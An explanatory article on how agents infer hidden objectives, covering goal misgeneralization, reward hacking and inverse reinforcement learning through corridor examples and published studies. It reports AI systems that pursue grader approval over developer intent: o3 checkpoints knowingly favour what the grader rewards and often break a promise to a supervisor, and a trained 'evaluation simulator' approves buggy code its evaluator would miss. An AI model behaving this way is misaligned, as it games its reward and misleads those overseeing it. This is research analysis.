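# Agents That Must Infer an Environment's Objective: What They Settle On and How Often It Is What the Designer Intended

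## What it means for an objective to be hidden from an agent

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model with access to a computer. Textbook agents are given a written objective, such as checkmating the opponent, but many real agents are not. A program may face an unfamiliar video game with no instructions. A neural network may receive points during training without a description of what the points are for. A household robot may have to watch a person to work out what they are trying to do. Each of these agents ends up acting towards some goal, which may not be the one its designer intended.

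The intended goal is what the designer wants. A proxy goal is a different goal that has led to the same feedback so far. Feedback means any signal about success, such as a reward, a score, or a notice that a level is complete. An agent with a proxy goal passes every test in which the two goals require the same behaviour, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

### A coin in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. It starts on square 5, and a coin lies on square 10. At each step the agent moves one square left or right. When it steps onto the coin, it receives one point and the attempt ends.

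That is a complete problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The corridor is the environment. A state, *s*, describes the environment at one moment, including where the agent and the coin are. An action, *a*, is a move. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The reward function, *R*, is the rule that determines this number, which here is 1 for stepping onto the coin and 0 for everything else. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The agent's policy, *π*, is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it. Many environments have a set of levels, which share the same rules but differ in layout.

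Learning algorithms look past the next reward to the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If *γ* = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin in five moves earns a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. An agent that first steps left and then turns round needs seven moves and earns 0.9⁶, about 0.53. Training therefore favours the direct route, even though speed was not specified as a goal. A policy's expected return, *V*, is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher *V*.

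Suppose the designer wants the agent to get the coin, and the coin lies on square 10, at the right-hand end, in every training episode. A reward function for the goal "reach the right-hand end" would give a reward of 1 for stepping onto square 10. It would therefore match the reward function for getting the coin at every step of every episode, however well or badly the agent plays. The outcome of training cannot depend on which of the two goals the designer had in mind. If you ran the training once for each goal, with the same random numbers, you would get the same network both times. If that network pursues the coin rather than the right-hand end, the reason is something other than the reward, perhaps the network's architecture, how brightly the coin shows up on screen, or luck.

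Only moving the coin can show which goal the agent is pursuing, and not every move does. An agent that runs right still picks up a coin on square 7 along the way, but if the coin is on square 2, the agent runs to the far end and gets nothing. The second case is a distinguishing situation, meaning one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy well. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. The definition deliberately doesn't require policies that are optimal for the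 true goal to be optimal for the proxy, because what matters is whether training discourages the proxy. The paper's example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. This is more realistic than the corridor because a few training levels do penalize pursuing the proxy.

### Three ways to hide an objective

One way to hide an objective is to give the agent no instructions and tell it only when it has completed a level, so that it must guess the goal during play. This notice is called a completion signal, and the games in the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) work this way. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a small program for each game. The program includes a world model, which predicts how each action changes the screen, and a goal hypothesis, which is an explicit guess about which screen counts as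 success. The agent gets far more evidence about the world model, because every move tests it, while only a finished level confirms a goal hypothesis. A state that the agent has reached without finishing the level cannot be the goal, but this rules out only one of many candidates.

An agent that completes a level learns that the state it reached counts as success, but not why. When the corridor agent steps onto square 10 and the level ends, the result is consistent with both "get the coin" and "reach the end". The next level usually helps the agent tell them apart if its layout is different.

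An objective is also hidden when training shapes a policy by reward without ever stating the goal. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. An agent that guesses wrong in a game can try again, but a trained policy typically enters new situations with whatever tendencies training left in it, and nothing corrects them unless somebody trains it further. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes with a single target object and then tested them in mazes with two. They point out that the training objective does not constrain which of two unfamiliar objects such an agent should head for.

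When a person or a program assigns the reward, another candidate goal is to please the grader, meaning whatever process scores the output. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a grader that makes no mistakes during training. The rewards then fit "say what is true" and "say what the grader believes" equally well. The grader's first mistake would separate these two goals, just as moving the coin does in the earlier example.

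The last way is to give the agent no feedback of its own and have it watch someone else. Inferring the reward function behind observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If somebody walks from square 5 to square 10 and stops, the agent can't tell whether they did it for the coin, and a thousand more walks down the same corridor would not settle it. This problem is called partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) draw a direct parallel with reward training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases, two goals fit everything seen so far but would call for different behaviour in some situation that has not yet come up.

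### Working out a goal and pursuing it

Whether an agent works out the intended goal is a separate question from whether it then pursues that goal. The two are easy to confuse because a system like Twin is built to pursue whatever goal it infers. Its planner searches for a state that the goal hypothesis accepts, whether or not that hypothesis is right.

Trained agents are not guaranteed to pursue the intended objective, even when their observations contain evidence that they are getting it wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order. The agent kept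 following the bot as negative rewards accumulated, although its observations included the rewards it had just received. Its behaviour alone does not show whether the network registered the error and carried on or never used the rewards in its observations.

Looking inside the network can sometimes help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game much like the corridor but with obstacles and enemies. They found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. An agent without a concept of the coin cannot have considered the designer's goal and rejected it.

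Language models can fail even when they can state the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that what its developers intend conflicted with what it believed the grader rewards, and then chose what it believed the grader rewards. They call it reward-seeking when a model conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. More evidence about the intended goal might well fix the CoinRun agent, but it seems unlikely to help a model that can already state that goal.

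Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing that task well. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything in the human sense. Unless an agent has an explicit goal hypothesis that people can read, "its goal" describes what it reliably does.

### Wrong reward, wrong generalization, or no skill

Put the coin on square 0 and suppose the agent walks right. What went wrong?

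Perhaps the designer rewarded the agent for reaching square 10 but wanted it to get the coin. The agent then earns full reward for useless behaviour, and the fault lies in the reward. Murphy discusses such cases as reward hacking, and Shah and colleagues call them specification gaming.

The reward may instead have been for reaching the coin all along. In that case the training feedback was correct, and the failure is goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by scoring the new behaviour with the original reward function. The unwanted behaviour scores high if the reward was wrong and low if the agent misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, when a designer specifies a goal badly and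 the agent then generalizes badly from that specification.

A low score can also come from incompetence. When Shah and colleagues flipped their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed to generalize, but it was not pursuing any goal. This failure was also milder, because doing nothing or acting at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1 in that world, while capably following the anti-expert led to large negative rewards.

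The definition depends on the word "competently", which is hard to make precise. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing some reward function or if it was running an arbitrary policy with no aim. If pursuing a reward function makes the path more probable and the score is still low, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, they tested a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For another policy, which had memorized a single route and got lost when its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In their main experiments they instead name a plausible proxy that fits the behaviour, though other proxies may fit it too.

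Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would bring it out. This seems sensible, but it makes some standard examples less clear-cut. For example, whether a network with no internal trace of coins is capable of fetching one depends on how quickly it would learn to, which somebody would have to measure.

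### What "how often" can mean

Studies report at least four kinds of measurement of how often agents settle on the intended goal, and these cannot be converted into each other.

For agents that guess during play, it is natural to count guesses by level. Skoutnev and colleagues report that their system's first goal hypothesis was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared, or 87.2%. They count a guess as right if reaching the guessed state completed the level, so in the corridor both goals would have counted as right. The figure also leaves out four levels that the system never cleared, and counting those as misses lowers the share to about 85%. The levels are not independent trials, because those within a game share their broad mechanics and the system carries its program and records from one level to the next. A good early guess therefore probably makes later ones easier.

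For trained policies, researchers can count training runs or test episodes. Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents with different training histories. They tested each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. If the agents choose the intended object 60% of the time for some pair, that could mean that 60% of the agents always choose it, or that every agent chooses it in 60 of its 100 episodes. A developer could train several agents and keep a good one in the first case, but not in the second.

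Episode counts also have the weakness of depending on where the coin is placed. If the coin is equally likely to be on any of the ten squares other than the start, five of which lie to the right, an agent that ignores coins and always runs right will collect it in 50% of episodes. A success rate therefore means little without a baseline for accidental success, which Langosco and colleagues calculate in CoinRun by working out how often a policy would hit the coin if it were invisible.

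The fourth kind of number avoids the problem by counting only choices in which two goals conflict. Højmark and colleagues gave an o3 checkpoint, taken late in a training run without safety training, a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after further training on documents describing a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after further training on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. The 78-point gap matters more than either figure alone because only the model's beliefs about the grader and the developers' leadership differed between the two conditions. Neither figure estimates how often the model breaks promises in ordinary use, where a conflict this sharp may be rare.

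## Proofs about inferring goals from behaviour

Counts like these depend on which agents and situations researchers chose to test. When an agent learns a goal by watching someone else, mathematicians can also prove how much of the goal would remain unknown even after unlimited observation. This depends on what the agent can assume about the demonstrator and whether the agent can change the environment.

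An agent that only has to repeat the behaviour it observes can copy it without inferring the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring a reward is better when the agent has to outperform the person it watches, cope with a new environment, or be interpretable.

### Which rewards explain a walk to the right

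Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with an observer who knows the environment, sees the demonstrator's whole policy and assumes it is optimal. The observer then looks for reward functions under which the policy would be optimal.

A shorter corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each step a walker goes left, goes right or stays, and collects the reward of the cell it is standing in. The walk never ends. The observer sees the walker go right from cells 1, 2 and 3 and stay in cell 4 for good. The discount factor *γ* is 0.9.

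To test a candidate reward, the observer first calculates the value *V* of each cell, which is the discounted reward the walker would collect from there onwards by following the observed policy. Staying in cell 4 forever is worth *R*₄ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10*R*₄. Cell 3 is worth *R*₃ + 0.9*V*₄, and so on back to cell 1. The observer then checks that the walker could never gain by taking a different action for one step. In each cell, the observed action must lead to a cell at least as valuable as any other action would, which here means *V*₁ ≤ *V*₂ ≤ *V*₃ ≤ *V*₄.

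For any environment with finitely many states, Ng and Russell's condition is

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

*P* is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy. *P*ₐ is the same table for always taking action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* is the list of values *V*, so the formula compares the observed action with each alternative in every state at once.

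If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero and the optimality condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. This holds for every policy in every environment, so any behaviour is optimal.

In the corridor, the condition comes down to three inequalities:

- *R*₃ ≤ *R*₄
- *R*₂ ≤ 0.1*R*₃ + 0.9*R*₄
- *R*₁ ≤ 0.1*R*₂ + 0.09*R*₃ + 0.81*R*₄

Many different rewards satisfy these conditions. For example, if cell 4 is worth 1 and the two middle cells are worth nothing, the cell at the far left can be worth up to 0.81 and the walker will still leave it. The table lists six candidate rewards, and its last two columns show what happens to them in two altered corridors.

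| Candidate | Rewards of cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | Open corridor | Wall before cell 4 | Gamble in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | fits | fits by a tie | ruled out |
| End and cell 3 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | fits | fits | fits |
| End and cell 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| End and start | 0.8, 0, 0, 1 | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | fits by a tie | fits by a tie | fits by a tie |
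| Start only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The open corridor alone leaves five candidates, so the observer needs another rule to choose among them. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. A common addition is a penalty on large rewards, which favours explanations with few rewarding states. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is moderate, this rule picks "end only" in the corridor. It would still pick "end only" if the walker valued cell 3 at a half.

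### Changing the environment to narrow the set

Suppose "end and cell 3" is the truth and there is now a wall between cells 3 and 4. A walker who starts on the left goes to cell 3 and stays there. This rules out the candidates that put value on cell 1 or cell 2, because a walker who valued either cell would have stopped earlier. "End only" remains possible only because cell 4 is out of reach, so under that candidate no move is better than any other.

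Next, the observer offers the walker in cell 3 a choice between staying there forever and going through a door that leads to cell 4 with probability 0.4 and to cell 1 otherwise, with no way back from either. If the end were the only cell with value, the walker would take the gamble. It stays, so cell 3 is worth at least 0.4. If it accepts the same gamble at probability 0.6, cell 3 is worth at most 0.6, and the observer can use further gambles to narrow the range as far as they like.

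*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turns this idea into a general procedure for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state with any probability. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the demonstrator choose within each pair, so each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. The demonstrator then chooses between each remaining state and a series of gambles between the best and worst states, and one environment can test all the states at once. The number of environments therefore grows only with log(*d*/*ε*), where *d* is the number of states and *ε* is the accepted error. For 100 states and an error of 1%, about 20 environments are enough.

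Amin and Singh treat two rewards as the same if one is a rescaled or shifted copy of the other, because paying in cents rather than dollars, or adding the same bonus everywhere, changes no choice. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, and their guarantee does not cover demonstrators who really are indifferent to everything.

Few experimenters can change an environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They measured the largest error in the inferred reward for any square. The best single maze they tried left an error above 5, more than half the largest reward. When the experimenter instead chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better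 of two methods of choosing mazes at random reached only 0.97, an error almost as large as one of the smaller rewards. Choosing mazes carefully clearly helped, but the simulated agent always acted optimally and the experimenter saw its full policy.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real demonstrators slip, and if the observer assumes they never do, one slip can rule out the true reward. Most later methods assume noisy rationality instead: the demonstrator usually picks good actions, and the costlier a mistake, the rarer it is. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in state *s* takes action *a* with probability

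*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βA*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βA*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. *A* is the advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others, according to how much return they lose. The number *β* sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At *β* = 0 it acts at random, and as *β* grows it approaches perfect choice.

Noisy choices can reveal more about the reward than perfect play does. In the open corridor with *β* = 1, a walker in cell 3 goes right 63% of the time, stays 26% and turns back 11% if only the end has value. If cell 3 is worth a half, the figures are 52%, 33% and 14%, because staying there sacrifices less reward. If nothing has value, the walker takes each action a third of the time. With enough observations, an observer can therefore distinguish three rewards that all fitted perfect play, and the zero reward no longer fits every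 behaviour. The observer must know *β*, however, since halving *β* and doubling every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a closely related model, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. In this model, the walker also accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action. To fit such a model, the observer guesses a reward and computes how a noisy walker would behave under it. The observer then raises the reward of cells that the real walker visits more often than the simulated one, lowers the reward of cells it visits less often, and repeats until the visit frequencies match.

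### What unlimited watching leaves open

Even with endless data from a noisy demonstrator, a whole family of rewards remains. One source of it is potential shaping. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ like this:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the corridor, let Φ be 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four cells. The walker now gets an extra 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for its three steps to the right, loses between 1 and 1.2 for any step to the left, and loses 0.3 for every step that it stays in cell 4. These changes look like a preference for moving right and against staying in cell 4, but they leave the walker's choices the same, including its mistakes. If it walks from cell 1 to cell 4 and stays there forever, the discounted extras add up to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. On any endless path, all the terms cancel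 except −Φ of the starting cell, which the walker cannot affect.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an unlimited amount of each kind of data would still leave undetermined. They find a second source of ambiguity when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 3 succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for arriving and 0 for slipping has the same average as 0 for arriving and 2 for slipping, and no demonstration on that floor can distinguish the two. Rewards for transitions that never happen, such as a jump from cell 1 straight to cell 4, can take any value. They treat both ambiguities as redistribution, meaning any change to the rewards that preserves the average reward of each action.

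| What the observer sees | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator that uses every optimal action | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every complete run | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards that no run can reach |
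| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Impossible transitions and at least the scale of the reward, sometimes much more |

In the last two rows, a judge with Boltzmann noise reveals more than a judge who never errs, which may seem backwards. The judge who never errs reveals only which of two pieces of behaviour is better, while the noisy judge errs more often when the two are close, so the frequency of errors also reveals how much better one is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise.

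Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. If a robot will take over the walk in the same corridor, the ambiguity left by an optimal or noisy demonstrator is harmless, because the same actions are best under every remaining candidate reward. For other uses, even error-free comparisons may not be enough. If someone prefers cell 4 to cell 3 and cell 3 to cell 1, the observer still can't tell whether they would give up cell 3 for a gamble between cells 4 and 1.

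If the environment changes, potential shaping stays harmless as long as the discount factor is the same, but redistribution can cause serious errors. If someone builds a passage from cell 1 to cell 4, an inferred reward of −100 for using it still fits the old demonstrations perfectly, but a robot with that reward will refuse to take the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the old and new dynamics differ, for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits the old data perfectly assigns that average to the affected actions.

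This doesn't contradict Amin and Singh's result, because the two papers allow different rewards. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states alone, so the reward can't be redistributed, and they observe behaviour in many environments. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the transition, and their observer here learns from only one environment. They suggest that data from several environments would reduce this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for maximum entropy demonstrators. Changing the discount factor helps because a Φ that cancels at *γ* = 0.9 no longer cancels at 0.5.

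None of this helps with situations unlike any in the data. If the state includes the coin's position, and the coin was at the right-hand end in every demonstration, every state with the coin on the left is new. Skalse and colleagues note that in such cases the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some answers over others.

### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown too

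So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. When the demonstrator is a person, the observer has to infer that too. A person who keeps buying lottery tickets may enjoy gambling or may misjudge the odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward *R* and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy *π* and looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = *π*. Without further assumptions, every reward fits the policy, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores it and returns *π*. This is true even though the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and watching them in more environments may not help.

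A helper that guesses the wrong reward can have high regret, which is the return its policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. The helper can't rule out that reward, because the behaviour is compatible with every reward.

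Scientists often escape this kind of trap with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and mechanically follows *π*.
- The person greedily collects a reward for doing whatever *π* prescribes.
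- The person hates doing what *π* prescribes and always picks the most hateful action.

In any reasonable programming language, all three explanations are only slightly longer than the simplest pair that produces the behaviour. A program can run that pair's planner on its reward to get *π*, then turn *π* into any of the three with a few more instructions. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little length. For example, the behaviour of someone who competently pursues the coin also fits a person who hates coins and is consistently wrong about how to avoid them.

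Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against simplicity is complete only if the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, which they conjecture but do not prove. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate values from biases.

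Critics reply that this shows only that the sensible explanation is complicated, not that it is longer than necessary. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might well generate it from real human values and biases. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could explain the history of the universe by "laws" that merely list every event, starting from an empty void, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

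The reply is a strong objection to the conjecture but a much weaker one to the upside-down explanation, since a planner that seeks the highest reward and one that seeks the lowest take about equally long to write down. The problem also differs from physics. Any pair that yields the right behaviour is good enough for predicting what someone will do, but a helper has to know which part of the pair to serve and which to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree in their judgements of one another's preferences and irrationality.

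### How a wrong model distorts the reward

In practice, IRL algorithms avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner, usually a noisily rational one. An error in that assumption causes errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose someone in cell 1 of the open corridor values that cell at 0.3, cell 4 at 1 and the cells between at 0. When the middle cells are worth nothing, staying is optimal if cell 1 is worth at least *γ*² times as much as cell 4. This person is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so their threshold is 0.25 and they stay. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 uses a threshold of 0.81 and concludes that cell 1 must be worth at least 81% as much as cell 4, when it is actually worth 30%. More data won't correct the error, because the person will keep staying.

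Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will be fully accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. They derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferences become faulty. They also note that most IRL work assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and that many are sensitive to risk.

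The experiments that Skalse and Abate review give some reason for worry. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that the results can be catastrophic when the observer is mistaken about which options the demonstrator had. For example, if the walker wrongly believes that a door is locked, an observer who thinks the walker knew it was unlocked will infer a dislike of whatever is behind it. Learning the behavioural model from data is another option, but a 2019 attempt by Shah and others met significant practical difficulties.

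### Recovering what a language model optimizes

Researchers have begun to use IRL on language models, whose training rewards are often hidden from outsiders. Language models can also infer rewards themselves. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they explain an expert's behaviour in simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. Code doesn't remove the ambiguity, but a person can at least read the program to see whether it checks for a coin or for the end of the corridor.

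Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL can recover a reward they already knew. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text (insults and other abuse). They treated the trained models' outputs as expert demonstrations and the untrained models' outputs as inferior ones, then fitted a reward that scores the expert text higher, using a single adjustable layer on top of a frozen language model.

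The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing, so the method does detect something about the model under study. But the 89% was slightly better than the score of the reward model used in the original training, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated that model's mistakes. Accuracy therefore measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, which isn't quite the same as how closely it matches what the training rewarded.

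Joselowitz and colleagues also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. In the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The rewards were also only partially identifiable. Of 60 saved during fitting, the paper compares eight that classified text about equally well, and some of these mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded clean ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates, but it is more of a problem for somebody who wants to know what an existing model is optimizing.

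In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by estimating a distribution over rewards. They score a text *o* by *θ* · *φ*(*o*), where *φ*(*o*) is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text and *θ* is a list of unknown weights. They model the probability that the trained model's text is preferred to the untrained model's as a logistic function of the difference in score. They start with a broad bell curve over the weights and update it on five batches of comparisons, using each result as the starting point for the next batch. Their models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

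For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the logarithm of the volume of plausible rewards was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after sequential rounds. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so this drop means only about 16% less spread per weight. In a model of this kind, new comparisons narrow the distribution even if the assumptions behind it are wrong, much as the observer in the corridor becomes more and more sure of the wrong reward.

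When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the inferred rewards, the reward from the first batch led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. The rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first reward separated existing texts reasonably well but was still a bad target for training, and this became clear only when a model produced texts unlike those in the comparisons. Using a larger model barely helped on a second task, judging helpfulness, where the inferred reward agreed with the preferred text in 72.5% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

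Both experiments had a known answer and a single, simple objective. Bou and colleagues treat each continuation of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) as a single choice, so their method cannot find goals that a model pursues over many steps. The reward in their toxicity experiments also came from an automatic classifier, so the model may have learned to get good scores from the classifier rather than to avoid toxic text. Distinguishing between the two would require texts that the classifier misjudges.

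## Proofs and arguments about which goal reward training selects

Several goals can fit everything that happened during training by reward, just as several can fit a set of demonstrations. Researchers have proved when a wrong goal can fit the training. It is harder to say how likely an agent is to learn one, because that depends on which of the fitting goals the learning algorithm tends to produce, and researchers mostly have arguments about that rather than proofs.

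### When feedback cannot separate two objectives

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Each distribution specifies how often different situations come up.

The two objectives can give different rewards at every step and still have the same best policy. In the eleven-square corridor with the coin always on square 10, one objective might give a point for the coin, while another subtracts a point for every step until the episode ends. Only the coin ends the episode, so under both objectives the best policy is to walk straight to it. If there were also an exit beside the starting square, with no coin on it, the best policy under the second objective would be to take the exit instead.

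The paper then proves a lemma about what training can produce in such an environment. It has two conditions:

- Training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, with nothing to favour one such agent over another.
- The tied objective diverges substantially from the intended one, meaning that on some new distribution every policy that is best for the tied objective does very badly at the intended one.

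Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective on the new distribution. The second condition excludes harmless ties, such as those from potential shaping.

The proof constructs an agent that acts optimally for the wrong objective everywhere. On the training distributions, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended objective, so it gets the maximum return and nothing in training rules it out. If the coin is on square 2, an agent that pursues the coin gets a return of 0.81, while one that pursues the right-hand end gets 0.

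The lemma depends mostly on the first condition. The paper defines this indifference relative to what developers know, so the lemma limits what they can guarantee. It would not apply to a developer who knew that an algorithm always preferred coins to corridor ends. The lemma also gives no probability, so its "may" could mean one training run in a million or all of them.

### Learning the evaluator instead of the truth

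The same paper applies the lemma to a model that answers questions. The developer wants an honest model, one that always gives the answer it considers most probable. Since the developer can't read the model's beliefs, an evaluator rewards the answers it considers correct. Training could therefore produce what the paper calls an evaluation simulator, a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

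One of the paper's examples is a model that judges whether code is correct. If an engineer labels 1,000 programs, and 20 of them contain a subtle kind of bug that the engineer always misses, a model that can spot the bug scores 980 by labeling every program correctly and 1,000 by predicting the engineer's verdicts. Every optimal model is therefore an evaluation simulator. The paper proves that this happens whenever the model can predict the evaluator's mistakes from what it observes. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because a model can't gain by anticipating them.

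Removing the 20 mislabeled programs makes the simulator a possible result of training instead of a certain one. Every remaining label is correct, so both kinds of model score 980 out of 980. By the lemma, training may still produce the simulator, which will approve programs with the subtle bug when it is used. This remains possible as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training distributions.

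Economists know how to design rules that make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the item every time, but developers want honest answers even when no reward depends on them.

The impossibility result covers only training that responds to behaviour. It would not apply to a method that could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and the paper suggests using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The proof's other assumptions favour developers. For example, it assumes that they and the model divide the world into the same variables, so a question always means the same thing to both.

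### How the prior decides a tie

Bayes' rule shows what feedback does to tied hypotheses. Imagine an observer of the corridor who starts with these weights:

- 60% on "reach the right-hand end"
- 30% on "get the coin"
- 10% on "touch something round"

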